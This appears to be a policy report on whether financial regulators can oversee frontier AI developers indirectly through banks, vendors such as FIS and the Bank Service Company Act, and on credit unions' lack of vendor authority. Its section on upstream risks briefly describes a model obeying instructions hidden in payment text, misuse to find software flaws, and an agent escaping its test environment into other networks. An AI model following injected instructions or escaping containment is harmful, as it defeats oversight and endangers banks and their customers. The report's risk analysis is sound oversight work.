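# Supervising frontier AI developers through the institutions that use their models

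## The question and the chain from developer to deployer

Governments often oversee a technology company through its customers. Bank supervisors, for instance, expect a bank to check the companies that supply its software, and can penalise the bank if it does not. This is indirect supervision, in which an authority oversees a supplier by imposing duties on the supplier's regulated customers. Under direct supervision, the authority can question, inspect or give orders to the supplier itself.

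Banks have begun to use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, on which many other organisations also build. Financial regulators have power over the banks, but few have any over the small number of companies that train these models. If a bank uses a sound model carelessly, its supervisor faces a familiar problem and can use familiar tools. An upstream risk is harder to deal with because it arises from how the developer trains, secures, changes or uses the model. Can a supervisor whose powers begin with the customer do anything about upstream risks?

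### One chain of suppliers

FIS is an American company whose software keeps records of transactions and deposits for thousands of financial institutions. In May 2026 it announced an AI agent to help banks investigate suspected money laundering. FIS (2026) said the agent collects evidence from across a bank's systems when a case opens, compares it with known patterns of laundering and brings the riskiest cases to a human investigator, who makes the decisions. The reasoning comes from Claude, a frontier model trained by the AI company Anthropic, whose engineers were working inside FIS to help design the agent. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were to be among the first users, and FIS planned a wider release for the second half of the year.

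Anthropic is the developer, the company that trains a frontier model and offers it to others. Amalgamated Bank is a deployer, an institution that uses the model in its own work or products. FIS sits between them as a technology service provider, or vendor, an outside company that performs technology services for a bank or credit union. The chain very probably includes a fourth company, because frontier models run on large numbers of specialised chips, which developers commonly rent from a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. FIS did not name a cloud host in its announcement.

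The bank signs with FIS, FIS has its own arrangement with Anthropic, and either FIS or Anthropic pays the cloud company. The bank does not need a contract with Anthropic. If it has none, Anthropic is a subcontractor from the bank's side, or "fourth party", meaning a supplier to the bank's supplier. FIS presents its place in the middle as an advantage, since client data stays on infrastructure that FIS controls and FIS keeps the record of what the agent did.

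The supervisor's powers cover only part of this chain. It can question the bank. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act also gives the federal banking agencies vendor authority, a legal power to examine the technology service providers of the institutions they supervise. As Van Loo (2020) notes in *The New Gatekeepers*, the power extends to outside work, such as bookkeeping or data processing, that a bank "causes to be performed for itself". FIS's work for a bank fits those words fairly clearly. It is much less obvious that they cover a developer the bank has never dealt with, or the owner of the data centre. Some regulators have no vendor authority. Others have broader powers and can designate a supplier the financial system depends on as a critical third party, which puts it under direct oversight.

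FIS's competitors Fiserv and Jack Henry have also picked developers on their clients' behalf. All three companies provide banks' core systems, the central software in which a bank keeps its accounts. According to Pape (2026), in *Jack Henry is using Google AI to defend 7,400 institutions*, Fiserv chose OpenAI and Jack Henry chose Google. A small bank may therefore come to rely on a frontier developer it didn't choose and whose terms it has never seen.

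### How supervision through a customer works

The chain starts with the regulator telling the customer that it remains answerable for work it has handed to someone else. The US Food and Drug Administration puts this about as strongly as anyone, treating a drug company's outside contractor as "an extension of the manufacturer's own facility". Bank supervisors also expect model risk management, the practice of testing, documenting and monitoring the models a bank relies on. This may leave a gap for products like the FIS agent, since Pape reports that the supervisory guidance that would govern the core providers' new tools excludes agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions on their own.

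The customer has to investigate the supplier before signing a contract and throughout the relationship, which bankers call due diligence. Facebook, which was under a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission, told the commission that it might send service providers a questionnaire about security and privacy, and that an audit would follow if the answers were worrying or the data was sensitive.

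The customer must write into the contract any powers over the supplier that it may want to use later. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects users of financial services in the United States, tells firms to state clearly what compliance they expect from a service provider and to attach enforceable consequences. Typical clauses give the customer the right to audit the supplier and the right to leave. These terms matter because, when a regulator has no power over the supplier, the public duty binds the supplier only through its contractual promises to the customer.

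Next, the regulator examines the bank's policies, its file on the supplier and its record of following up problems. If the regulator finds the bank's oversight inadequate, it penalizes the bank, which is then supposed to put pressure on the supplier.

Van Loo illustrates the whole sequence with the CFPB's first enforcement action, in 2012. Capital One had hired a call centre that dealt with cardholders with low credit scores. The centre's staff departed from the bank's script, told some customers that add-on products were free, and implied to others that they had to buy them. Customers paid about $140 million for the products over two years. The CFPB faulted the bank's monitoring but found nothing wrong with the script. It imposed a $25 million penalty and forbade Capital One to recover the money from any third party. The bank also had to submit a new oversight policy for approval, audit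 its service providers on site, and keep the right to end a contract if a provider did not comply. The CFPB chose to work through the banks, although it could have pursued such service providers directly.

The method can fail even when the customer monitors its vendor. Citibank went further than Capital One and reviewed recordings of its telemarketers' calls. The telemarketing firm knew which calls the bank would review and used a misleading script on the others. In 2015 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $35 million.

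### When a private firm can police another

The standard theory comes from *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), which uses "gatekeeper liability" to mean the liability of private parties who could disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. The usual example is an accountant who refuses to sign a fraudulent company's books. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) sets out Kraakman's four criteria for when the law should compel this role: practicable penalties do not deter serious misconduct; private parties have too little reason of their own to step in; the gatekeeper is able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers; and legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent parties, since a business that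 has to watch its partners will treat the honest ones with suspicion too.

He also distinguished the roles a gatekeeper might play. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities, a bouncer turns away parties that fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches and influences a partner over a long relationship. Supervisors mostly ask banks to act as chaperones to their vendors, with the option of becoming bouncers.

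Van Loo noticed that regulators have moved this job from accountants and lawyers to large companies at the centre of the economy. This matters because a company can dismiss an auditor it finds too strict, whereas a bank that audits its call centre is the paying client and can take its business elsewhere. Van Loo weighs several factors that determine whether this arrangement works better than ordinary regulation, and three seem especially important for AI.

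A client may know more about its supplier than the regulator does, because it deals with the supplier every day and may have more staff for the purpose. Goldman Sachs employed about 950 people in compliance by 2016, while the CFPB's monitoring group had 416 to examine Goldman and many other large banks. But firms often outsource because they lack the expertise themselves. Van Loo reports that banks were already finding it extremely difficult in 2020 to monitor vendors of AI services such as chatbots and fraud detection. The models were far simpler then. Suppliers may also keep secrets from a client that could become a competitor or later hire a competitor, and they have less to fear from a public inspector.

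A client's main leverage over a supplier is the threat to take its business elsewhere, and Van Loo points out that losing one client hurts less when the supplier has many others. The client's leverage also depends on how quickly and cheaply it can replace the supplier. Replacement looks hard for core banking systems. Vigna (2026), in *It will take more than an AI wand to dislodge bank core providers*, attributes challengers' difficulty in winning business from the big three to the industry's competitive structure. Most of Van Loo's examples pair a very large client with a much smaller supplier. Where the supplier was also large, regulators did not rely on the client to police it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government brought actions against both BP and Transocean, the owner of the drilling rig that BP had hired. BP paid close to $20 billion and Transocean $1.4 billion.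 Van Loo concludes that regulators may need to do more themselves as the client's power over its supplier shrinks. A frontier developer seems to me closer in size and bargaining power to Transocean than to a call centre.

The remaining factor is incentive. A client has to lose more by neglecting its supplier than it saves, which is why the CFPB would not let Capital One pass on its penalty. A badly written rule can reward a firm for not looking. Zittrain recounts how a New York court in 1995 held the online service Prodigy to a publisher's strict standard for defamatory posts because it had undertaken to screen them. Four years earlier, CompuServe had escaped liability because a court considered it a passive conduit. Bank supervisors avoid rewarding inattention by treating the failure to look as the offence. They have more trouble with clients who monitor for show, or who share a supplier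 and leave the checking to one another. *Multiple Gatekeepers* (Tuch, 2010) extends the theory to such cases, where one gatekeeper's power to deter fraud depends on what the others do, and suggests reforms that would compel them to cooperate.

There is little evidence that any of this works, and Van Loo is careful not to endorse it. He calls the largest firms "untested as external regulators", whereas one study of public inspection found that more frequent visits by the Environmental Protection Agency cut factories' pollution by about three per cent. His most encouraging case is that of credit reporting agencies. The CFPB criticised how they monitored the companies that send them data, and later found better procedures, including agencies that had stopped accepting data from offenders. These procedural improvements do not show how many errors disappeared from people's credit files.

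### Four kinds of upstream risk

Kraakman wrote about misconduct, which a gatekeeper stops by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. Upstream risks do not always fit that account, because a developer may create one without breaking any law, and the harm may not depend on the bank's cooperation. It helps to separate four kinds of upstream risk, using the money-laundering agent as the example where it applies.

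The service may fail or change without notice. For example, the developer might replace its model with a new version overnight. The agent might then stop flagging a certain pattern of transfers and rate it as harmless, even though neither the bank nor its vendor has changed anything.

A fault in a model may also affect everyone who uses it. The model might misread a certain type of shell company, or follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in the text of a payment. Every bank whose software relies on that model would then make the same mistake at about the same time. This is a form of concentration risk, the risk that many institutions fail together because they depend on the same supplier.

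Outsiders may misuse the model. A criminal with an ordinary subscription could ask it to find a flaw in a bank's payment software, and then use the flaw to break in.

Finally, harm may come from the developer's own training and internal use of a model, possibly long before it sells access to anyone. Thieves might copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Or an agent running on the developer's network might get out of its test environment and into another organisation's computers.

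These can run into each other, as when stolen weights end up with criminals. They still call for different things from a supervisor, and five questions help to judge whether supervision through customers can supply them:

1. Authority: whom may the regulator examine or give orders to? Is it the deployer alone, or also the vendor, the cloud company and the developer?
2. Information: what can the regulator, or a customer acting under its rules, find out about the model and about the company that trains it?
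3. Leverage: what can either of them do to make the developer change course, and could they afford to carry out the threat?
4. Passage through a customer: does the harm travel by way of a regulated institution, so that more care on that institution's part could stop it?
5. Remedy: once something has gone wrong, who has to pay or make repairs, and does that correct the fault where it began?

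## Examining the companies that run banks' technology in the United States

The three federal agencies that supervise banks in the United States can examine a bank's vendors directly, rather than relying on the bank for information about them. They are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises banks with a national charter, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits. Between 2020 and 2023 the three agencies carried out 41 to 46 vendor examinations a year, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Significant Service Provider Examination Program* (2025). The credit unions' regulator has no such power, although GAO, the audit office of Congress, has recommended since 2015 that Congress consider granting it. If federal bank supervisors can already examine a frontier developer, the power most likely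 comes from a 1962 law that Congress passed with cheque clearing in mind.

### What the Bank Service Company Act covers

*Time to Admit the Limits of the Bank Service Company Act*, by Richards, who managed the Federal Reserve's supervision of bank technology in the late 1990s, traces the law to small banks that wanted to share machinery. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, they were setting up joint ventures to clear cheques and do other routine work so that they could compete with larger rivals. The *Bank Service Company Act* allowed banks to invest in such companies, and it originally required banks to secure access for regulators by contract. In 1978, Congress replaced the condition on outsourcing with a duty to notify the regulator, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Richards dates the agencies' more direct authority over outside vendors to the same amendment.

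The present rule is section 7(c) of the Act (12 U.S.C. 1867(c)). It applies whenever a bank under regular federal examination "causes to be performed for itself, by contract or otherwise" a service that the Act authorises, wherever the work takes place. The bank's federal agency may then regulate and examine the work as if the bank were doing it itself on its own premises. The bank must notify the agency within thirty days after the contract is made or the service is performed, whichever comes first.

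If a bank moves its ledger from its own computer room to a vendor's data centre, examiners can still check the backups there and hold the vendor to the same standard. This power covers only the service provided to the bank, so being able to inspect how FIS keeps a bank's accounts does not make an examiner the supervisor of everything else FIS does.

The list of covered services is old-fashioned, starting with sorting cheques, calculating interest and mailing statements, and ending with "any other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions" performed for a bank. Another section of the Act authorises a wider set, including any service except deposit-taking that the Federal Reserve had found permissible for bank holding companies by November 1999, a date fixed in the statute.

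The agencies have read these words broadly. The FDIC counts call centres, card-payment processing, security monitoring, software development and mobile banking as covered, though the Act names none of them. Shearman & Sterling's *Fintechs May Be Subject To The Bank Service Company Act* (2021) also counts major payment platforms and cloud companies as covered. Federal Financial Analytics, a consultancy, gives the broadest reading. After the data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, it told clients that the agencies had successfully applied the Act to any vendor with "as little as a contractual relationship" with an insured bank. Cunningham's *The Limits of the Bank Service Company Act* (2024) is more cautious, saying that the Act lets regulators supervise "enumerated services" and that Congress should revise its scope.

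A vendor may not know that it is covered, because the bank must notify the regulator, not the vendor. Shearman & Sterling advised financial technology companies to ask their bank customers whether any had named them in such a notice.

### An examination from selection to report

The agencies have wide discretion over which vendors they examine and how many. They sort these vendors into two groups that the Act does not mention. Significant service providers are large and complex. The three agencies agree on which vendors to put in this group, manage their supervision largely from national offices and examine them every year. Regional service providers are smaller, and each serves banks in one part of the country. The agencies examine them every two to four years, sometimes less often, and each examination covers a single point in time.

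In choosing significant providers, the agencies consider how many banks a company serves, the assets those banks hold and the volume of payments the company processes. FDIC officials say they also weigh how badly a disruption would hurt the banks and how quickly and cheaply the banks could replace the service. One significant provider may have ten bank customers and another more than 4,200.

Examiners follow a handbook that the agencies share, and rate the company in four areas:

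- audit, which concerns the company's own checks on its systems
- management
- development and acquisition, or how the company builds and buys technology
- support and delivery, or how it runs that technology for customers

The examiners score each area from 1 ("strong") to 5 ("critically deficient") and add a composite score on the same scale. Their report contains findings and recommendations, with the most serious listed as concerns requiring attention, alongside management's responses. A covering letter goes to the company's board.

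The composite score determines which banks see the report. If the score is 4 or 5, the agencies send the report to the client banks they regulate, though the procedure differs somewhat between agencies. If the score is 1, 2 or 3, a client gets the report only by asking. The bank must have a current contract with the vendor or show that it had one at the time of the examination. A small bank deciding whether to buy the FIS anti-money-laundering agent therefore could not read the examiners' report on FIS until it had signed a contract with the company.

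The agencies have also kept quiet about the programme. Richards recalls that neither banks nor vendors could disclose any part of an examination, because officials feared that vendors would advertise it as a federal seal of quality. The agencies never published the list of the largest companies, which numbered between 12 and 20. Despite this secrecy, many community banks believe that regulators have in effect approved the established core providers, according to the American Fintech Council's *AFC Comment Letter on Community Bank Engagement with Core Service Providers* (2026). The council, whose members include those providers' competitors, thinks this belief deters banks from trying other providers.

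### What the auditors found

The FDIC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, has audited the agency's part in the programme twice. The first audit, *The FDIC's Regional Service Provider Examination Program* (December 2023), covered the smaller vendors. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General in 2025, that audit found that the agency had set no goals or measures for judging the programme and did not track how long its reports took to reach banks. Richards puts the wait at up to six months, by which time the reports were often out of date.

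In April 2025 the FDIC told the inspector general about five improvements, including better ways of spotting overdue examinations and a comprehensive inventory of vendors and their client banks. Banks had been required to report their vendors for more than forty years, yet the FDIC apparently still lacked a complete record of which banks relied on which companies, which is a more basic weakness than slow paperwork.

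The second audit, published in August 2025, concerned the significant providers. Between August 2024 and May 2025, the auditors reviewed the programme's procedures and interviewed officials from the FDIC and the other agencies and representatives of two trade associations. They counted 55 examinations of significant providers and 118 of regional ones from 2020 to 2023. The 55 examinations covered 16 companies, nine of which the agencies examined every year.

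The auditors could not tell whether this part of the programme was effective, because the FDIC had set no measurable goals for it either. They called the agencies' selection of vendors "highly subjective" and poorly documented. The agencies were already developing a scoring method, the Inherent Risk Methodology Analysis, to decide which companies to add, which to drop and how often to examine the rest, but it was unfinished in May 2025. Until it was ready, the auditors wrote, the FDIC had no assurance that examiners were spending their limited time on the riskiest companies.

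Both trade associations said that banks still struggled to obtain examination reports and that the reports were out of date when they arrived. The auditors made no new recommendation about this because the FDIC had just told its regional offices to record each request and aim to deal with it within 45 days. The 45 days start when the bank makes its request, so an office can meet the target and still send a report on an old examination.

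The FDIC accepted the auditors' only recommendation, to set goals and measures for both parts of the programme and finish the scoring method. It promised to do so by 31 March 2026 and said it would treat the method as final once it had used it in its own work. It is unclear whether the FDIC met that date. The inspector general listed the recommendation as open when the audit was published, and closes recommendations only after confirming that the agency has done the work.

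The examinations may still have prevented failures that no audit would count, for example if an examiner caught a weak backup system at a core provider. But the programme has run in some form for half a century, and its defenders have little evidence that it works. Richards mentions a 2017 review in which the Federal Reserve's own inspector general found no formal governance structure for the examinations of the largest vendors and too little guidance for examiners on how to apply the Act.

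These weaknesses would probably matter more with AI. Four trade associations note in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026) that the AI models banks use change continuously and may behave differently across contexts. A bank that waits six months for a report could receive an assessment of a model it no longer uses.

The scoring method might also rank a developer inaccurately. Anthropic does not process banks' payments, and a community bank may use its models only through the vendor FIS. A developer could rank below a small regional payments company if the agencies count only direct customers, but near the top if they count every bank that depends on its model through a vendor.

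Skill is another problem. Richards estimates that about 600 of some 10,000 federal bank examiners specialise in technology, and remembers examiners with dated skills visiting global technology companies every few years to tell them "how often to change passwords". Richards admits to exaggerating slightly, and the memory is from the 1990s and comes from someone whose superiors had asked for the programme to shrink. Even so, people trained to inspect data centres and recovery plans would probably struggle to judge whether a developer had tested a frontier model adequately.

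### Whether the Act reaches a frontier developer

The agencies do not publish the names of the companies they examine, so an outsider cannot tell whether the agencies have ever examined a developer. The legal case therefore has to rest on the law's text and on how the agencies have used it.

Whether access to a model is a covered service seems to depend on how the bank uses the model. The money-laundering agent's job would be clerical and statistical work if junior bank staff did it by hand, and the FDIC already treats data processing as covered. The OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025) lists artificial intelligence alongside cloud storage among the essential functions that outside companies provide. It also reminds vendors that the agency can examine "certain services" they perform for banks, but does not specify which.

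A developer could answer that it sells banks a general tool, on much the same terms as it offers a law firm, and performs no service specifically for them. On this view, a bank has not outsourced a banking function when an employee uses a chatbot to polish a press release, because the bank is still doing the work itself. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court might find that the developer performs a service for the bank when its model is used in a laundering investigation but not when it is used on a press release. Regulators' authority over the developer would then depend on how the bank used the model, even though an upstream risk such as the theft of the model's weights is the same for every use.

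It also matters how the bank buys the model. Many banks will get a frontier model through a cloud company or, as with FIS, inside a vendor's product. The agencies can examine the cloud company or vendor. They have examined cloud services, and Federal Reserve staff visited Amazon in 2019. To examine the developer as well, they would have to show that the bank "causes" the developer's work to be performed for itself. The words "by contract or otherwise" help the agencies, because a bank can presumably cause work to be done without signing a contract. Section 7(d), which authorises orders and regulations to prevent evasion of the Act, also helps them.

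However, the thirty-day notice fits a relationship between a bank and its own vendor, and a bank using the FIS agent would naturally report only FIS. Even Federal Financial Analytics, which offered the broadest reading, started from a contract with the bank. An examiner at FIS could still ask how FIS checks Anthropic, but this would again be indirect supervision, through FIS instead of the bank.

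Authority over a service might not extend to how the developer trained the model, but the own-premises rule gives the agencies a decent argument that it does. If the bank had built the model in its own offices, examiners could have asked what data went into it and how the bank tested it, and the Act allows them to regulate the performance of the service to the same extent. They also already rate vendors on development and acquisition, so they are used to looking at work that precedes the service. The OCC has shown some willingness to interpret "service" broadly. Its 2025 request treats billing as "an inherent component of performing a bank service", and if billing is part of the service, testing a model before release could be too.

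Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says the OCC will have to consider whether it is examining specific services performed for a bank or trying to regulate technology companies more broadly. Developers would use this distinction to argue for limits on examinations, because they train a frontier model for all their customers, usually before any bank has agreed to use that version. Examiners might be able to review the tests and security controls behind a model that banks are using today. It would be much harder for them to examine a model that the developer has not released and runs only for its own research. No bank has caused anything to be performed in that case, so the own-premises rule does not apply. Nor does it apply when a criminal uses a subscription to attack a bank that has never bought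 the model.

### Whether examiners can give orders

If an examiner finds a serious fault at a bank, section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets the agency fine the bank and order it to stop. Lawyers disagree about whether these powers extend to a vendor.

The doubt comes from how the Bank Service Company Act is arranged. Section 7(b) applies the section 8 enforcement powers to a "bank service company" as if it were an insured bank. The Act defines such a company as one that insured banks own entirely, like the cheque-clearing ventures of the 1960s, so FIS and Anthropic do not qualify. Section 7(c), which covers everyone else, provides for "regulation and examination" and does not mention section 8. A vendor's lawyer would argue that Congress left the enforcement powers out deliberately, since it had granted them one paragraph earlier.

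The agencies can reply that "regulation" must mean more than "examination". If they may regulate a service to the same extent as if the bank performed it, they should be able to order the vendor to fix it, just as they could order the bank. Section 7(d) also lets them issue the orders they need to carry out the Act's purposes. Paul Hastings, another law firm, reads the Act as letting regulators take enforcement action against the vendor as well as the bank, regardless of which law was broken. Cunningham concludes that the enforcement powers need revision.

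Covington notes that, separately from the 1962 Act, the banking agencies can take action against an "independent contractor" who knowingly or recklessly takes part in certain unlawful conduct affecting a bank. This power would suit a case against a vendor that helped a bank falsify its accounts. It is a poor fit for a developer that changed its model in good faith and so caused the laundering agent to miss suspicious transfers, because the developer might have been careless without being reckless.

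The agencies have rarely taken public enforcement action against these vendors. Richards lists two cases. In 1999 First Data, a payments processor, agreed to correct weaknesses in its preparations for the year 2000 computer problem. In 2013 Jack Henry made an agreement about its disaster recovery plans. Both were written agreements, which are milder than orders or fines, and Richards doubts that the agencies can use those harsher measures against vendors. Vendors occasionally objected even to being examined, but as far as Richards knows, nobody formally tested the issue. The collapse of Synapse, a company that connected banks with financial apps, made clear that the FDIC could not take over a failing vendor the way it can take over a failing bank.

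The agencies have also used the Act to make rules, including one in 2021 that requires service providers to give notice of serious cybersecurity incidents. Richards approves of that rule because it solves a specific problem cheaply, and would like the agencies to have clearer emergency powers instead of a standing programme of visits. For AI, a similar duty might be more useful than an annual examination, though it would still apply only to incidents connected with services the Act covers.

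First Data and Jack Henry depended on banks for their business, so they had a strong reason to sign. A poor rating also threatens such a company, because regulators then send the report to its client banks, which may look for another vendor. A frontier developer sells to every industry and could more easily withstand losing some banks or a fight in court. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors' *State Model Language for Examining Technology Service Providers* (2015), drafted for states to adopt, shows how Congress could at least settle the legal question. It covers any service "related to the business of banking" and lets a state's commissioner take enforcement action against the vendor itself.

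### The debate of 2025 and 2026

For decades, few people outside the agencies paid attention to the Act, until the OCC asked in November 2025 for comments on community banks' relations with their technology vendors. The OCC's main complaint was about core providers, the three largest of which served more than 70 per cent of American depository institutions in 2022. Small banks described long contracts, high fees for leaving and bills full of errors.

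The OCC asked 33 questions, several of them about possible changes to how the Act works. It raised the possibility of letting a bank read the examiners' report before signing a contract, which the present system oddly does not allow. It also asked about a registry in which vendors themselves would disclose contract terms and keep the notices about their bank customers up to date. The registry might give a fuller picture of which vendors banks depend on, like the inventory the FDIC set out to build, but it would cover developers only if the OCC treated them as service providers. The OCC also asked what difficulties banks face with their vendors over artificial intelligence and how it might use its powers to help. The document does not propose examining developers.

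In replies that arrived in January 2026, banks and financial technology companies wanted more supervision of core providers, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers* (2026). The American Bankers Association, the banks' largest lobby, suggested that the regulators expand direct examinations of vendors and publish more about vendors' performance, including outages. According to American Banker's *Banks say core provider power needs to be checked*, it also wanted regulators to support an industry initiative to set AI standards covering model design, training data, testing and monitoring. Training data is upstream of the banks, so the association was asking for help with something its members cannot inspect themselves. A developer could still refuse to follow the standards if they were voluntary.

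The American Fintech Council argued that when risk is concentrated at a vendor, regulators may achieve more by dealing with the vendor than by repeatedly telling each bank to fix the problem. ICBA (2026), the association of community banks, asked for less duplicated supervision and better access to information, and opposed new mandates or price controls on core providers. Fiserv replied that it was already designated a significant service provider and examined annually, a level of oversight it called "virtually unmatched across the financial services sector". It objected to a public database of complaints, which it said would expose confidential information and distort competition.

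Some FDIC officials told the inspector general in 2025 that they did not want to shape the market for bank technology or appear to endorse particular vendors. They also did not want to suggest that managing vendor risk was the regulator's job, because they regarded it as the bank's. So even an agency with authority to examine vendors may prefer to use it as a supplement to indirect supervision.

The trade associations' May 2026 paper addresses AI most directly. The Consumer Bankers Association wrote it with ICBA, the American Fintech Council and a standards group, after a roundtable that included Anthropic, Fiserv, JPMorgan Chase and current and former officials. Taking part in the roundtable did not imply agreement with the paper. The associations argue that a bank cannot credibly threaten to leave a dominant cloud or AI company, and so lacks the leverage that vendor oversight depends on.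 They propose that banks report vendors that refuse reasonable requests for information. The agencies could then look for patterns in the reports to decide which vendors to examine.

The paper is more cautious about the Act itself. Participants worried about a shortage of examiners, about which vendors the law covers, and about examining huge technology companies under rules designed for banks. The associations respond that many of these obstacles are matters of priority. For instance, they think it is not obviously impossible for an agency to send a vendor the kind of formal demand for correction that it sends a bank. But they do not recommend "immediate reliance" on the Act, and they ask the agencies to study whether its scope is adequate now that AI developers are becoming critical suppliers.

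In the meantime, the associations would like the agencies to announce that they are prepared to use the power against vendors that persistently refuse to cooperate. The associations believe this could change vendors' behaviour without any examinations. It might work on a core provider that knows the agencies can examine it. But a developer with good lawyers may notice that the threat depends on unsettled law, and the threat gets weaker if the agencies never act on it.

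The associations also want the agencies to confirm that a bank's duties extend only to the companies it contracts with. The bank could check that FIS has a sound programme for supervising subcontractors, but would have no duty to vet Anthropic. This is sensible for a community bank, which could learn very little about Anthropic anyway. But unless the agencies establish their own authority over subcontractors, only FIS would have a clear responsibility to question Anthropic. If the law does not give the agencies that authority, the associations want them to say so plainly and take the problem to Congress. They add that the agencies would have only a handful of cloud companies and model developers to examine, so the number should not be an obstacle.

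## Credit unions and derivatives brokers: regulators without authority over vendors

The Bank Service Company Act gives the federal bank regulators some authority over banks' vendors, though how much is open to argument. Some other American financial regulators have no such law. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises and insures credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their members, but it cannot examine the companies that run their technology. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, supervises brokers but not their software suppliers. Both agencies have to influence vendors almost entirely through the credit unions and brokers that use them, so their experience gives some idea of what indirect supervision can do on its own.

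### A power that lasted less than four years

In March 1998, when many people feared that old software would fail at the start of the year 2000, Congress gave NCUA temporary power to examine credit unions' vendors. That power expired on 31 December 2001.

NCUA's *Third-Party Vendor Authority* (2022), which argues for restoring the agency's power over vendors, lists earlier appeals to Congress. In 1999, before the power expired, GAO asked Congress to consider extending it, and GAO raised the matter again in 2003 and 2015. Its 2015 report, on cybersecurity at banks and credit unions, warned that a vendor's failings could quickly harm the credit unions relying on it. From 2015, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators under the Treasury Secretary, made the same request in its annual reports. NCUA's inspector general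 made a similar recommendation in 2020. Five of the agency's chairmen, from both parties, told Congress about the problem.

NCUA proposed a small change to the Federal Credit Union Act. The Act still contained the 1998 provision and the subsection that had ended it, so the agency's draft bill mainly deleted that subsection. NCUA wanted to examine all vendors, but it asked for enforcement powers only over credit union service organisations (CUSOs), companies that credit unions own or invest in to provide shared services. A House committee approved a vendor-authority bill in May 2022, according to Regulatory Report, but the bill did not become law.

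NCUA then changed its position. In December 2024, FSOC still wanted Congress to give both NCUA and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) authority over vendors, according to Regulatory Report's *14 key risks for U.S. financial stability cited in council's annual report* (2024). A year later, FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) requested that authority only for FHFA. An endnote explains that NCUA had determined it "may have sufficient authority to monitor these risks through information sharing agreements".

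An agreement with the banking agencies could give NCUA their reports on a vendor that serves both banks and credit unions, but there would be no report to share on a vendor that no other agency examines. The endnote mentions only monitoring, and an agreement to share information would not let NCUA order a vendor to fix problems.

Congress does not appear to have restored NCUA's authority over vendors in 2026, and the agency had stopped asking for it. Todd Harper, an earlier chairman, had made the request in NCUA's annual cybersecurity report, according to CUInsight's *NCUA releases annual Cybersecurity and Credit Union System Resilience Report*. NCUA's *2026 Cybersecurity and Credit Union System Resilience Report* (2026) contains no such request, although the agency acknowledges there that a credit union may be unable to see a vendor's security controls. Later in 2026 NCUA briefly had no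 chairman or board members, until Crews, President Trump's nominee, took over, according to Law360's *NCUA No Longer Leaderless As Crews Sworn In, Named Chair*. It is unclear whether Crews will revive the request.

### What NCUA can do without the power

NCUA relies mainly on examining credit unions, including how they choose and monitor their vendors. Since 2023 it has also required credit unions to report significant cyber incidents within 72 hours. They reported 588 incidents between May 2025 and April 2026, including some at vendors, and NCUA identified no systemic threat among them.

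In September 2026 NCUA joined the three banking agencies in proposing new guidance on managing third-party risk. The agencies extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America. Such guidance can help a credit union decide what to ask a vendor, but it does not oblige the vendor to answer.

NCUA has somewhat more power over credit union service organizations (CUSOs) than over outside vendors. A credit union that owns part of a CUSO must include a contract clause giving NCUA access to the CUSO's books and records. NCUA cannot enforce the clause against the CUSO directly, but if it finds a serious fault, it can make the credit union give up its stake or loan. That could put pressure on a small CUSO that depends on credit unions for capital, though selling the stake would not repair the software. NCUA has no such leverage over an outside vendor with no credit union investors.

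Until 2013, NCUA also invited vendors to accept voluntary reviews. NCUA reports that several declined, and these may well have been the vendors that most needed a review. Others accepted a review but rejected the examiners' recommendations, including some to improve network security and protect members' data.

For a while NCUA relied on the banking agencies' authority, taking part informally in their joint examinations of significant service providers. The banking agencies ended this in 2016 because NCUA had no legal power to examine vendors. NCUA's later confidence in information sharing is a little surprising, since it had already lost one arrangement that depended on the goodwill of other regulators.

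Everything else depends on the credit union's own bargaining power. Many credit unions are small and have volunteer boards, which NCUA said in 2022 lacked the clout and expertise to monitor vendors fully. FSOC similarly said in a 2025 report that community banks and small firms have trouble obtaining contractual rights and have fewer resources for due diligence. In that report, FSOC stopped asking Congress to help NCUA.

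### AI that credit unions buy from others

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI in finance conducted from November 2023 to May 2025, GAO interviewed officials from seven federal regulators, as well as financial institutions, technology companies and trade groups. GAO reported that credit unions were using outside companies' models for data processing, stress testing, risk management, loan decisions and customer support. NCUA, a credit union and a credit union association told GAO that credit unions typically cannot afford to develop AI themselves. GAO warns against generalising from its interviews, but if most credit unions do rely on outside models, most of their AI risk is also vendor risk.

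GAO found that NCUA, unlike the banking agencies, lacked both authority over vendors and adequate guidance on model risk management. Such guidance shapes the questions examiners ask a credit union about its models.

NCUA's guidance covered only models of interest rate risk, and the agency had last updated it in October 2016. Its officials acknowledged that credit unions now used models for most kinds of financial decisions, including loan underwriting and fraud detection. The guidance did not address how to select a model or how often to review the policies governing it. GAO had planned to compare each agency's guidance with the risk management framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but found too little in NCUA's for a meaningful comparison. NCUA's examiners could consult the banking agencies' guidance but did not have to follow it.

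NCUA generally agreed that it should improve its guidance, but promised only to review current practice and provide "information and clarity" to examiners and credit unions. GAO replied that the agency should update the guidance itself, and in mid-2026 still listed the recommendation as open. The trade association America's Credit Unions was less concerned, and believed that guidance the Federal Reserve and OCC issued in 2011 could plausibly cover most current uses of AI.

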